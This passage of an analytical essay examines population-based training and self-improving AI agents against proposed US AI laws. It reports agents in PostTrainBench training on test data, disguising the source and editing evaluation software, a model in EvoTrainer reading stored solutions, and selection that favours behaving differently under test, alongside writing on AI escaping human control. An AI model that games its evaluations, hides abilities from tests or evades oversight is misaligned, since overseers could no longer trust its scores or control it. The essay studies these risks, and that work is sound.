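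Once a system is above the threshold, the details of PBT hardly affect whether a run is legal. According to The Standard, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune covered systems during the pause, or deploy any they had not yet released. Any training run on such a system would therefore be illegal, whether it was a population run, eight separate runs without any copying, or a single run of one hour.

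A developer therefore couldn't make the run lawful by removing the exploit step. The word "modify" might also apply to overwriting one member's weights with another's, but exchanging weights serves no purpose if no member is training. The pause would apparently allow backups, since they don't change the system. Below the threshold, it would allow PBT with any number of copies.

For the same reason, the threshold can't be used to define recursive self-improvement. An enormous run would exceed it even if people made every decision. A small model that designed and trained slightly better models could stay below it for many generations, during which only the precursor clause would apply.

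Tom's Guide reports that after the pause, companies would need government authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models. The new department could also order companies to disconnect dangerous systems from the internet or disable them. For a population, such an order would have to cover the stored checkpoints as well as the running members, because anyone with the base model and suitable software could load a checkpoint and resume the run. The eight-member run produced roughly 2,600 checkpoints, by the estimate given earlier.

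### Systems that change their own objectives

Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act adds a criterion that the computing threshold does not cover: whether a system changes its own goals. Published descriptions of the plan differ on an important detail. Stan reports a ban on models that recursively improve themselves or that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. Common Dreams describes a ban on AI capable of improving itself "and modifying its objectives without human input". Both accounts rely on CNBC, which received a summary from Khanna, and the final wording may differ from both.

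If the ban joins the two behaviours with "and", it would apply only to systems that do both. A model that kept designing better successors while pursuing one fixed goal would fall outside the ban, even though its successors could arrive faster than people could examine them. With "or", either behaviour would trigger the ban, which suits its stated purpose better but makes it more important to define what counts as an objective.

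In the eight-member run, the outer loop can switch between two formulas for turning marks into corrections. In the robot experiments of Petrenko and colleagues, the outer loop changed the size of the rewards. Both settings affect what a member learns, and a strict regulator could call them objectives. But Stan's version of the ban refers to "core" objectives. If the core objective of a PBT run is the score that determines which members survive, the researchers fixed it in both cases. The networks also had no part in changing the formula or the rewards. The eight-member run therefore falls outside both versions of the ban.

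The reference to shutdown controls matters because the program that supervises a member forces a replacement or new hyperparameters after a crash. If an operator stopped a single member without notifying this program, the program might treat the stop as a crash and restart the member. Khanna's ban would not apply, because no network would have resisted being switched off. Still, operators should have a command that stops the supervising programs together with the members, and should test it before the run.

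The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and an agency approved the activity. According to Stan, the agency would focus on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and would license model training and deployment. Those companies would then need a licence for a population run, as for any other training. Khanna also plans criminal penalties for employees who disable safeguards, logging or containment systems. The penalties would apply to PBT as they would to a single run.

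### Using a new model to build the next one

Amodei proposes slowing the loop down. In the second part of his essay, he still calls a pause on AI development infeasible and undesirable, but he includes "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" among five principles for legislation. The limit is a waiting period before a new frontier model may help build later ones. Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has committed to 14.

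In the earlier example, where each model makes research 50 percent faster, the sixth model would take about seven weeks if the fifth could help from the first day. A 90-day wait would rule out that help for the whole project, while a 14-day wait would rule it out for only the first two weeks.

The waiting period would not affect the eight-member run, because a model with 4 billion weights does not advance the frontier. But if a company applied PBT to a frontier model, it would matter whether copying a checkpoint into another member counts as using the model in research. If every copy required a 14-day wait before the next, the 82 replacements would take more than three years. That rule would also make ordinary training impossible, because each round of training starts with the weights from the round before.

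It makes more sense to distinguish between a model that researchers are working on and a model that does some of the work. A checkpoint that a program copies and trains further is being worked on, while a finished model that writes training code, suggests experiments or grades its successor's answers is doing some of the work. Both kinds could appear in a single population run. In Xu and colleagues' experiment with simulated e-mail and calendar tasks, the original language model judged some of the answers. If a company used its newest frontier model as the judge while training the next one, that model would be helping to make a future model more capable, and the waiting period should apply.

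On this reading, the waiting period leaves a lot of room for PBT. A company could fit five 66-hour runs into 14 days, or about 22 to 33 into 60 to 90 days, with each run starting from the best weights of the one before. The model might improve considerably during its own waiting period without contributing to the research. The rule would still serve its purpose, which is to slow a loop in which AI does the research. Amodei lists pacing the frontier as a separate principle, so he evidently doesn't expect the waiting period alone to limit all progress.

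The start of the waiting period could cause more trouble, because a population has no obvious moment when training ends. Anthropic's 14 days begin after the company has trained a model, but one member of a population may stop while others continue, and the company may resume training from a stored checkpoint weeks later. A company could keep a run officially open for months while using its best checkpoints in research. To prevent this, the waiting period would have to apply to any checkpoint the company puts to work, whether or not the run has ended.

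A developer might also have to satisfy several rules at once. Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. Zvi Mowshowitz criticises much of Amodei's essay in his newsletter thezvi but strongly agrees with him on this. Stricter state laws might well increase safety, but each could define self-improvement differently, so the same population run could be lawful in one state and of doubtful legality in another.

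### Work that no human reviews

The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would not prohibit any training run. According to the office of Rep. George Whitesides, one of its sponsors, it would direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to track how far AI systems can research and develop later models on their own. Federal evaluators who have testing agreements with companies could request internal figures on "AI-driven development", including estimates of how much work no human reviewed and how the companies made those estimates.

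Whitesides warns that small glitches can grow into major security risks when people "let machines train machines". Taken literally, that phrase describes PBT and almost every other kind of machine learning. If a company with a testing agreement did a run like the eight-member one, it would have to decide whether to include the automatic replacements in its figures. No person individually reviewed the 82 replacements or the 204 hyperparameter changes. But the outer loop is an ordinary program with fixed rules, so the development was automated but not AI-driven.

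Including the replacements would also make the figures misleading. Doubling the population more than doubled the number of replacements but didn't give AI a larger role in the research. A company with a few big populations could report thousands of unreviewed decisions. Another company might report only one, in which a language model designed the next model's training method and nobody checked the design. The second company would be much closer to recursive self-improvement.

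Working time is a better measure than the number of decisions. If an engineer needed 15 minutes to review a replacement, checking all 82 would take about 20 hours. That is a fair estimate of the human review that the outer loop made unnecessary, and evaluators could compare it with the weeks of work that an AI research assistant might do. But the estimate depends heavily on the assumed 15 minutes, and a company could choose a figure that suited it. Mowshowitz similarly worries that a company could fairly easily game the risk reports that Amodei proposes. The bill's provision on methods would help, because evaluators could see how a company had arrived at its estimate and recalculate it.

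The bill would also require federal evaluators to test frontier models directly, before release, for the ability to carry out AI research on their own. The test doesn't depend on how the company trained the model, so it would detect a capable AI researcher produced by either a population run or a single run.

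## What selection can favour that nobody intended

People started the eight-member run, the number of members never grew, and every copy stayed on a known machine. These facts address the fear of copies that nobody can find, but they don't determine what kind of model the run produces.

Population-based training contains two optimisers, procedures that search for higher values of some number. Training inside each member adjusts the model's weights to earn better marks. The outer loop then spreads the weights and hyperparameters of the members with the best scores. It has only the scores to go on, so it treats a member that learned well the same as one that got lucky or found a fault in the test.

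### Luck and the loss of variety

In the eight-member run, each copying decision rests on a test of 229 puzzles with two attempts at each, or 458 answers. Suppose all eight members are equally good and would solve 75 percent of such puzzles in the long run. If the puzzles were all equally hard, the standard deviation of a single score would be

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 458) ≈ 0.020, or 2 percentage points

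On average, the luckiest of the eight would then score about 78 percent and the unluckiest about 72. The rule replaces a low-ranking member that trails the best by more than 5 percent of the best score, here 3.9 points, so chance alone could cause it to overwrite a member that was no worse than its donor. The real noise is smaller, because a model solves some puzzles every time and others never. Truncation selection in the 2017 design protects even less against such mistakes, since it replaces the bottom fifth however small the gap.

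Stored records also let selection favour luck. Members took a test about every 24 minutes, producing roughly 1,300 scores in 66 hours. Any old record that matches or beats the current best can become a donor. Nobody retests these records, so a lucky score stays eligible until a running member beats it. Testing each donor on fresh puzzles before copying it would have added only 82 tests.

Copying between equally good members does no immediate harm, but it ends a lineage. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss in populations of 20 language-model agents that used the same model and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In one version, a program removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with altered copies of randomly chosen others. After 25 rounds, an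 average of 6.7 of the 20 original lineages survived, although no agent had any advantage. In another version, about as many agents were lost per round, but the replacements descended only from the five most profitable agents. An average of 1.3 lineages survived, and in eight of ten runs the whole population came from a single founder.

These agents inherited prompts rather than weights, but inheritance works the same way in both cases. If all members of a population share a recent ancestor, they probably also share any defect that the score missed. An engineer who compares them with one another will then see nothing unusual.

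### Faults in the test and settings that move the score

The original puzzle collection behind the eight-member run had serious faults. In one type of sliding puzzle, 3,070 of 6,024 boards had no solution, so a model that always answered "no solution" would have earned about half the marks. In two arithmetic games, the marking program accepted operations that the rules forbid. Xu and colleagues corrected these and many other faults. Without the corrections, training would have rewarded models for exploiting the faults, and once one member found such a trick, the outer loop could have spread it to others. In separate runs, each model would have had to find the trick itself.

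The usual safeguard is a separate test set that is never used for selection. Xu and colleagues used one set of puzzles for copying decisions and another only to report results. A member that scored high on the first set by luck, or by adapting too closely to it, will usually score lower on the second. But the safeguard fails when both sets share the same fault, such as a marking program that accepts a forbidden operation.

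Changeable evaluation settings cause a similar problem. Members could alter their own evaluation temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. In the eight-member run, it started at 0.6 and could move between 0.05 and 0.75. Training attempts always used a temperature of 1, so this setting had no direct effect on learning. Changing it could still raise a member's score and make other members more likely to copy weights that were no better than their own.

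The separate test set can't reveal this because it also uses each member's current temperature. Xu and colleagues therefore repeated two experiments with fixed evaluation settings. On AppWorld they also fixed the maximum response length. The table gives average test scores in percent.

| Test | Separate runs | Population, fixed evaluation settings | Population, changeable settings |
|---|---|---|---|
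| Nemotron | 49.28 | 58.60 | 60.57 |
| AppWorld, normal | 76.99 | 82.77 | 84.73 |
| AppWorld, harder | 56.83 | 60.33 | 63.18 |

Between 55 and 83 percent of the population's advantage remained, so most of it did not depend on these settings. Each figure comes from a single population, and the two- or three-point differences between the last two columns could be partly due to chance.

A gain from a better temperature is legitimate, since anyone who uses the finished model can choose the same temperature, but crediting it to the weights would be a mistake. The outer loop can make the same mistake, because a recipient takes each of the donor's hyperparameters only half the time and so may receive the weights without the temperature that raised their score.

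### Gains that cost later progress

PBT tends to lower the learning rate too early because a member's current score, even when accurate, can be a poor guide to which member will do best in the end. Smaller steps let the weights settle instead of overshooting good values, but they slow later progress. Suppose one member cuts its learning rate and its score rises from 60 to 66 percent, after which it would level off at 71. Another keeps its high rate and reaches only 61, but would eventually get to 76. If the outer loop compares them then, it may overwrite the second with the first.

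Dalibard and Jaderberg measured the damage on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, with 50 networks in each population. They trained a new network from scratch using the sequence of learning rates that PBT had found. It reached 71.7 percent accuracy, compared with 76.6 percent for a network trained with a hand-tuned schedule.

Their remedy, FIRE PBT, divides the population into several groups and runs ordinary PBT within each. The first group still selects for the current score. Every other group selects for members whose weights improve quickly when trained with the settings of the group below it.

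To measure this, an extra worker called an evaluator copies a member's weights and trains them with the hyperparameters of the best member in the group below. The program compares the learning curves of the evaluator and that best member only from the point where both have reached a similar score, because a network that starts lower often climbs faster. If the evaluator improves significantly faster, its weights replace the best member's. A network can therefore spend a long time at a high learning rate in an upper group and then move down to groups with lower rates.

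FIRE PBT reached 76.5 percent on ImageNet and did better than ordinary PBT on two simulated robots. It still relies on a substitute measure, because Dalibard and Jaderberg assume that the faster-improving of two similar networks will end up better. They could recognise the original failure on ImageNet because a good schedule was already known. On a new task, the short-sighted result might have looked like the best one available. The learning rate in the eight-member run rose before it fell, so it was not cut immediately, but nobody has compared that schedule with one chosen for the long term.

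### Qualities that the score leaves out

Selection can also change qualities that nobody measures. In the experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues, every agent solved the same five-digit multiplication and subtraction problems. One version fined agents for wrong answers, while another paid for any answer but charged for each token of output. When an agent went bankrupt, a language model created its replacement by rewriting a successful agent's prompt.

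When agents were fined for errors, accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent. When they were charged for output instead, average length fell from 309 to 160 tokens and accuracy fell from 37 to 10 percent. Some prompts in that population came to include instructions such as "Silence is mandatory". The agents never learned the payment rule, received no feedback and kept no memory, so none of them can have planned this. Models do this kind of arithmetic better when they write out the steps, which selection for short answers removed.

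The result is less surprising than it sounds, because the researchers rewarded wrong answers and chose a task in which length and accuracy were known to be correlated. Still, it shows that a population can lose a valuable ability without any member aiming for that. Without selection, accuracy drifted up from 38 to 67 percent. This rise was not statistically significant with ten runs, but the model that rewrote the prompts may have tended to add instructions to work carefully.

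In the eight-member run, the outer loop could change how often members practised each of the 35 types of puzzle. In the version with poor starting settings, some types ended up with nearly 40 times the weight of others. If the test contains few puzzles of some type, a member can neglect that type and lose very little on its score. The published results don't show whether any ability suffered in this way.

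### Rewards that evolved in Capture the Flag

In *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) let the outer loop alter the rewards of agents playing Capture the Flag. Two teams of two played on new maps generated by a program, and the team that brought the other's flag back to its own base more often in five minutes won. Winning is a poor training signal because it comes only once, at the end of a game, and doesn't show which of thousands of actions helped. Each agent therefore had its own internal rewards for events along the way, such as picking up the flag or tagging an opponent.

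The researchers trained 30 agents together, each for about 450,000 games. Each agent's training increased the internal rewards it collected. The outer loop compared agents by how often they won, and after each copy it randomly changed the internal rewards as well as the hyperparameters. In a tournament with 40 human players, the trained agents reached a rating of about 1,600 on the Elo scale used in chess, compared with about 1,300 for strong human players and about 1,050 for average ones. The agents had also learned to defend their base, follow a teammate and wait in the opponents' base, although nobody had programmed these tactics.

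A rule against AI that changes its own objectives, such as the one Khanna plans, would apply to these agents in the same way as to the robots whose rewards the outer loop adjusted. It would cover them only if it banned every automatic change of reward, because agents were copied throughout on the basis of winning games.

A ban limited to core objectives fits the danger better, but it is only partly true that people set the goal in such a run. People chose winning as the goal, while selection determined how much an agent should value tagging an opponent. What it took to win also changed, because the agents played against each other and their opponents kept improving. To know what a finished agent learned to pursue, someone would have to examine its final internal rewards and how they developed, as well as the initial instructions.

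### Organisms that stopped copying when tested

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Lehman, Clune and colleagues, collects researchers' accounts of evolution experiments that went in unexpected directions. One came from computer scientist Charles Ofria, who worked with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves inside a simulated world. He wanted to stop them from evolving faster replication, so after each mutation his system moved the mutant to a separate test environment, measured how fast it copied itself, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent.

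Replication in the main population sped up anyway. The test environment supplied different input values from the main one, and organisms evolved that did not copy themselves when they received the test's values. They passed the test and then replicated quickly outside it. Ofria made the test's inputs match the normal ones, but organisms then evolved that used their faster methods only some of the time, so some still passed. This did not require any organism to understand the test, because the system deleted those that replicated faster in the test and the descendants of the others took over the population.

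This is a researcher's recollection, not a controlled comparison. Unlike PBT members, the organisms copied themselves, so faster replication directly increased their numbers. A network in the eight-member run gains nothing from being able to copy itself.

Developers trying to comply with a ban can also select for traits they didn't intend. Suppose a company adds a test for dangerous abilities to the outer loop and overwrites every member that fails. Selection then favours members without the ability, but equally members that have it and don't show it under test conditions. A company can reduce this risk by keeping a second safety test out of the loop, just as Xu and colleagues kept their reporting puzzles out of the copying decisions. The second test also needs a different format and marking method, or a member that evades one test may evade both.

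### Breeding and natural selection

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues more broadly that selection among AI systems will tend to favour selfish ones, whose behaviour helps their own information spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend it. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others. He expects AI systems to meet all three as companies and armed forces compete. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law", for example, has more options than one told never to break it, and may therefore win more business.

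PBT meets all three conditions, but Hendrycks's conclusion also depends on competition weakening human control and on the systems acting in the world in ways that affect their own spread.

Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that the three conditions are only a minimum, and that evolution can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions, a framework they borrow from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. They consider the most important dimension to be how far intelligent agents direct the process. Human developers choose what to keep and can foresee some effects of a change, so AI development resembles the domestication of animals, in which breeders may select for docility and obedience. Boudry and Friederich still accept part of the warning, agreeing that superintelligent systems could become a grave danger if they "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision.

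They argue that natural selection weakens when innovations pass freely between lineages and when engineers redesign systems in large leaps. Neither condition fits PBT well, because each set of copied weights has one donor, the family tree has clear branches, and the hyperparameters change by small random amounts. In those respects, PBT is more Darwinian than most AI development. It is still breeding, because people choose the score and the copying rule. Boudry makes the same distinction in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, and classes methods with human benchmarks and human control of reproduction as domesticated evolution.

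The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels are more worried. The abstract of their April 2026 paper, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in open environments. The eight-member run is a breeder scenario. According to Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), the three agree with Boudry and Friederich that the debate about AI risk focuses too narrowly on human-level intelligence. Müller, Szathmáry and Steels write that evolvable AI might become dangerous long before it reached that level.

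Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) insist in *Reply to Boudry* that breeding can also go wrong. Breeders judge complex systems by their behaviour, and tests of behaviour can easily miss rare but catastrophic failures. A simple calculation supports them. If a model does something harmful once in 10,000 answers, a test with 458 answers has only about a 4.5 percent chance of containing an example. Even then, one extra wrong answer lowers the score by about 0.2 points, far too little to trigger a replacement. The behaviour would appear about 60 times over the run's roughly 1,300 tests, but a program that only marks puzzles right or wrong would not report it.

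That is a strong reason to examine the finished model, but it applies equally to a model from a single run. Copying makes the problem worse mainly by spreading one lineage's hidden failure to every member of the population.

Müller and colleagues also describe how an AI system could escape controlled breeding. A system that can deceive people and act on its own might use those abilities to gain others, including replication with inherited changes. They cite the recent self-copying experiments as evidence that this is possible, and argue that regulators should act on the worst outcomes within the range of expert opinion. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian research institute, reports their demand that centralised human control over the reproduction of AI systems be "absolute and complete". Taken literally, this could rule out the eight-member run, which has no central coordinator,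 although people control all its machines and wrote the rule that each machine follows.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful, but think regulators will struggle to apply it without measurable thresholds. Regulators could measure whether a system's own behaviour affects how widely it spreads. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) deals with AI systems that help design their successors, and predicts that earlier systems' success in "designing and propagating their descendants" will shape later ones. Even in that theory, people at first decide which lineages receive computing power. In the eight-member run, the networks don't design anything. A member that could install itself on another computer would get the same puzzle score as one that couldn't, so selection would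 neither favour nor remove that ability.

A different score could change this even if the copying rule stayed the same. Suppose a company selected chatbot checkpoints by how many users renewed their subscriptions. People would still have chosen the score, the population would still be fixed, and every copy would still be on a known machine. But a model that made its users dependent on it, or talked them out of cancelling, would be copied more often.

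## Versions in which a model makes the decisions

In the eight-member run, researchers wrote the copying rule and random draws changed the settings. Other systems give part of this work to language models. Five steps lead from ordinary PBT to agents (language models that act through software tools) that train other models by themselves. Each step changes the answer to at least one of the five questions about a run.

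Ordinary PBT is step one: a fixed rule copies members between known machines, and people set the score and the range of changes.

### Step two: members train one another

In step two, members write each other's training problems. In *PopuLoRA*, Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues (2026) trained four "teachers" and four "students", each a small set of additional weights on the same 7-billion-weight base model. A teacher writes programming problems, a student attempts them, and an ordinary program runs the code to check the answers. The teacher's reward rises as the student fails more often, so a problem solved in a quarter of attempts earns 0.75. But a problem the student never solves earns nothing, which discourages impossible ones, and an invalid problem loses the teacher a point.

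Every ten training steps, the outer loop ranks the members of each group by a rating based on these contests and replaces the weakest, for about 40 replacements in the main run. It creates each new member by either altering one strong member's weights at random or mixing the weights of two, so the new member isn't a plain copy. Because a lineage can have two parents, a regulator who counted computing power per lineage would have to decide how much of each parent's training to include.

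This changes what is copied and, partly, who sets the goal. People still specify the reward formula and the checking program, but the teachers write the problems that determine the ratings, so a student's survival now depends partly on what another model writes. Copying still follows a fixed rule.

The researchers compared the population with a single model that wrote and solved its own problems. The single model drifted towards easy problems, and by step 100 some of its programs only multiplied a number by three. On LiveCodeBench, a test of recent programming-contest problems, the population averaged 27.0 percent and the single model 17.3. Across seven mathematics tests, the population averaged 38.2 and the single model 34.1. On two other programming tests, the gain was under two points.

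These figures are weak evidence about the effect of copying. Each of the eight members received as much training as the single model, so the population received about eight times as much in total, whereas Xu and colleagues gave both sides of their comparison the same budget. One teacher paired with one student, without a population, also beat the single model on most tests. Castanyer and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to separating the two roles.

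### Step three: a language model runs the population

At the end of their paper, Xu and colleagues propose the third step, in which a language-model agent would choose donors and changes in place of the fixed rules. The agent could also alter things that random multiplication cannot, such as a member's standing instructions or the software around it. They have tried this and call current systems fragile, because the results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, the choice of agent and how they described the possible changes to the agent. They published no scores, so nobody can yet compare such a run with one under the fixed rules.

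In these versions, a model decides whether to copy. Replacing that model with a source of meaningless text would stop the copying or make it random, which would not happen in the eight-member run. The rest of the setup could stay the same, with copies overwriting members on eight known machines and members only answering puzzles. In that case, controlling the copying would not bring the model any closer to a machine that the operators don't know about.

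A model's decisions would be harder to inspect. An auditor can recalculate every decision of a fixed rule from the stored scores and random draws. For a language model, she would need the exact model version and all its inputs and outputs, and even then she might not learn why it preferred one donor to another.

If the agent picks values from ranges that people have approved, people still control what can vary. If it can write new training code, they control only the score, and they lose that control too if the agent can edit the score.

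### Step four: an agent rewrites its own program

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a theoretical program, the Gödel machine, that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test.

The experiment started with one coding agent, built from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a simple Python program with two tools, one to run commands and one to edit files. In each of 80 rounds, the outer loop picked a parent from an archive of agents. The parent read the records of its own test results, proposed an improvement and wrote it into its program, which produced a new agent. If the new agent ran and could still edit code, it joined the archive. High-scoring agents were more likely to be picked as parents and agents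 with many children were less likely, but every agent had some chance. A weak version could therefore lead to a strong one much later. The best agent's line of descent included two versions that scored worse than their parents.

The score rose from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs to fix, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The researchers included Polyglot partly because they suspected that SWE-bench was in the models' training data. The language model never changed, so the whole gain came from changes to the program around it, including a more precise editing tool and a routine that makes several attempts and picks the best. The improved program also helped other models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 59.5 percent on SWE-bench with it and 19.0 percent with the original.

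Three answers differ from those for ordinary PBT: the copy consists of program text and contains no weights, it can run commands and produce further altered copies, and the changes can include anything a programmer could write in Python. But a fixed rule again determines which agent is copied, because the agents can't modify the archive or the selection of parents. The researchers kept each agent in a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) with a time limit, monitored the changes to the code and kept a complete record of descent. They report no harmful behaviour.

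A second version of the experiment removed recursive self-improvement by having the original agent make all the changes, instead of the agents it produced. Scores rose at first, but the gains soon tapered off. An agent that has become better at programming therefore seems to become better at improving agents, which is feedback that PBT lacks. The unchanging language model still limits how much agents can improve this way.

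Other self-modifying systems can change more of themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a task. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

### Step five: agents train new weights

The agents in the fifth step train the weights of other models. Autoresearch, a 2026 program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, is a simple case. A language-model agent proposes a change to the code that trains a small model, runs the training and checks the score. People provide the task and the score, and the training code carries over from one attempt to the next.

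In *EvoTrainer*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to manage reinforcement learning for models with 4 and 9 billion weights. After each run, Claude reads the records, works out what went wrong, writes new analysis tools if the existing ones don't explain the problem, and drafts the next version. It can change the rewards, the data and the tools available to the model in training, but the software that runs and marks the repair tasks stays fixed. People set up the workspace, approve each training run before it starts and confirm which versions to keep.

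After training under EvoTrainer, the 9-billion-weight model solved 38.2 percent of software-repair tasks, compared with 33.8 percent under the best configuration the researchers had developed by hand and 30.2 percent before any reinforcement learning. EvoTrainer also beat the hand-developed configuration in mathematics, but only matched it in competitive programming and, with the smaller model, in software repair. An Autoresearch-style agent that used only scores reached 33.3 percent on software repair with the 9-billion-weight model. In competitive programming, it left the model slightly worse than before training.

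The comparison probably makes EvoTrainer look slightly better than it is. The researchers seem to have used the same 77 software tasks to track successive versions and to report the final result, and they trained each version only once. The figure for Autoresearch is also identical to that of an early EvoTrainer version, so it may not come from a separate experiment.

One episode supports letting a model make such decisions. An early version scored 48.8 percent, far above everything else, because the model in training had found the correct solutions in the stored history of the code it was supposed to repair. EvoTrainer's checks exposed this, and the same version scored 31.0 percent after the researchers removed the history. The outer loop of the eight-member run uses only scores, so it would have copied the cheating model.

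In *PostTrainBench* (2026), Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues gave each agent a small base model, a benchmark, one powerful graphics processor, internet access and ten hours. People choose the model, the benchmark and the rules. The agent then finds the data, writes the training code and decides which version to submit, and nobody approves anything during the run. The score is a weighted average over four base models and seven benchmarks. Two later systems add structure to the agent's work. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) supplies ready-made procedures for preparing data, training, testing and keeping records, and doesn't let the agent switch to other training software. *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives its agents a library of more than 300 research papers to plan from and makes them change one component at a time so they can tell which change helped.

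| Agent or comparison | Published | Score, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Base models without training | March 2026 | 7.5 |
| Base models shown worked examples | March 2026 | 18.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 23.2 |
| GPT-5.4 with AutoTrainess | June 2026 | 26.9 |
| GLM-5.2 without TrainExplorer | November 2026 | 31.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | November 2026 | 32.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | November 2026 | 36.2 |
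| GLM-5.2 with TrainExplorer | November 2026 | 39.0 |
| Official versions from the models' developers | March 2026 | 51.1 |

The March result was weaker than it looks, because a few worked examples in the prompt raised the untrained models from 7.5 to 18.1 percent. By November, worked examples could no longer account for most of the gain. Small differences in the table still mean little. GPT-5.4, working through OpenAI's own software, scored 20.2 percent in the tests of Rank and colleagues, 23.2 in those of Yu and colleagues and 19.0 in the *TrainExplorer* comparison. This spread of 4.2 points is larger than the 3.7 points that AutoTrainess added to GPT-5.4. AutoTrainess helped a weaker agent more, raising DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 12.1 to 19.6 percent.

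The agents also had to leave the test questions out of their training data, but several didn't. A language model that Rank and colleagues used as a judge flagged Opus 4.6 for breaking this rule in 12 of 84 runs. In one case, the agent had changed the names of functions in test problems, apparently to hide where they came from. Another agent, Kimi K2.5, failed to train a usable model and submitted the developer's finished version instead. In an early trial with simpler instructions, an agent edited the evaluation software to raise its score. People had set the goal, but the agent had access to the file that defined it.

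Almost every answer differs from those for the eight-member run. The agent decides which checkpoints to keep and what to change. It works on a single known machine, but it has internet access and can run any command. EvoTrainer gives the model similar freedom to design the training, but a person must approve each run.

### Whether the improved system has to make the decisions

PBT might count as recursive self-improvement only when the system being improved also makes the decisions. Zhang and colleagues draw a similar distinction between their machine and earlier systems, in which a fixed agent designed by people produced all the others. The table applies this criterion to five of the systems.

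| System | What improves | What designs the changes | What selects the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-member run | Additional weights of the members | Ordinary training and random draws | A fixed rule |
| PopuLoRA | Additional weights of teachers and students | Training on the teachers' problems, and random draws | A fixed rule |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's program | The agent | A fixed rule |
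| EvoTrainer | The weights of a separate model, and Claude's analysis tools | Claude | Claude recommends and people confirm |
| PostTrainBench | The weights of a separate model | The agent | The agent |

The criterion correctly excludes ordinary PBT, because the networks improve but make no decisions. It covers the Darwin Gödel Machine if a system only has to design the changes, not also choose which versions survive. It excludes the agents in PostTrainBench because they are no more capable after their ten hours than before. That is reasonable for a ban on recursive self-improvement, but the criterion would be a very poor test of which runs need supervision, since these agents work without human approval and sometimes break the rules.

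"The system" is also hard to define. In the Polyglot experiment, the agents used Claude to rewrite their programs and OpenAI's o3-mini to take the test. The combination that improved was therefore not quite the one that made the changes, so a lawyer could argue that nothing in the experiment had improved itself.

Suppose that a company uses last year's model to run the training of a much stronger new one. The new model makes no decisions and the old one doesn't improve, so the criterion is not met. Whether that is the right verdict depends on what the company does next. In the earlier example of an accelerating loop, the first model took 12 months to develop, and each new model then made research 50 percent faster. If the first model stays in charge for good, every later one takes 8 months:

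12 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 36 months

The company finishes four models in three years and never speeds up again, whereas the loop in which every new model helps would fit any number of models into the same period. Zhang and colleagues' agent stayed the same and its gains tapered off, which is consistent with this. But if the company puts each finished model in charge of training the next, it creates the loop even though no model trains itself. Two models that took turns training each other would have the same effect.

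Applying the criterion therefore requires following the chain from one model to the next and checking whether a model that the loop has improved later helps to run it. This could happen in practice. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a system that generates tasks for practising post-training, which developers can use to train that skill into a model. A model trained this way would be better at the work that the agents in PostTrainBench do.

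In the published experiments, strong models train small ones. Yu and colleagues also tried smaller models as agents, including Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, but they performed poorly. A year-old model may be capable enough for the job, though, and some developers might prefer it to their newest one because they have had more time to study its behaviour. But a weaker model may fail to notice when a stronger one cheats. EvoTrainer's checks caught a model with 9 billion weights reading the solutions, but this is little evidence of how well they would work on a model more capable than Claude.

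None of the systems in the table updates the model that makes its decisions. The Darwin Gödel Machine improves the program that does the improving but does not change its language model. EvoTrainer and the agents in PostTrainBench train new weights but do not use the trained models to make the next decisions. Zhang and colleagues name as future work an agent that rewrites its own training code and so updates its own model.

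### A boundary on a gradual series

A critic can object that this series of designs has no natural boundary. Many designs fall between a fixed threshold and a language model, such as a program that learns from earlier results which settings to try, a small network that predicts which member will do best, or a language model that may only choose from a list. Anyone who bans one of these has to explain why the design just before it is acceptable, and the difference will always look too small to matter.

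The objection is correct about neighbouring designs, but it doesn't show that a rule is impossible. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour works even though driving at 51 is about as safe as driving at 49, because typical cases on the two sides differ a great deal and the police can measure which side a driver is on. A program that multiplies learning rates by random factors is similarly easy to tell from an agent that rewrites its own code. Some harmless runs will end up on the wrong side of any line, so the penalty for a narrow breach should be mild.

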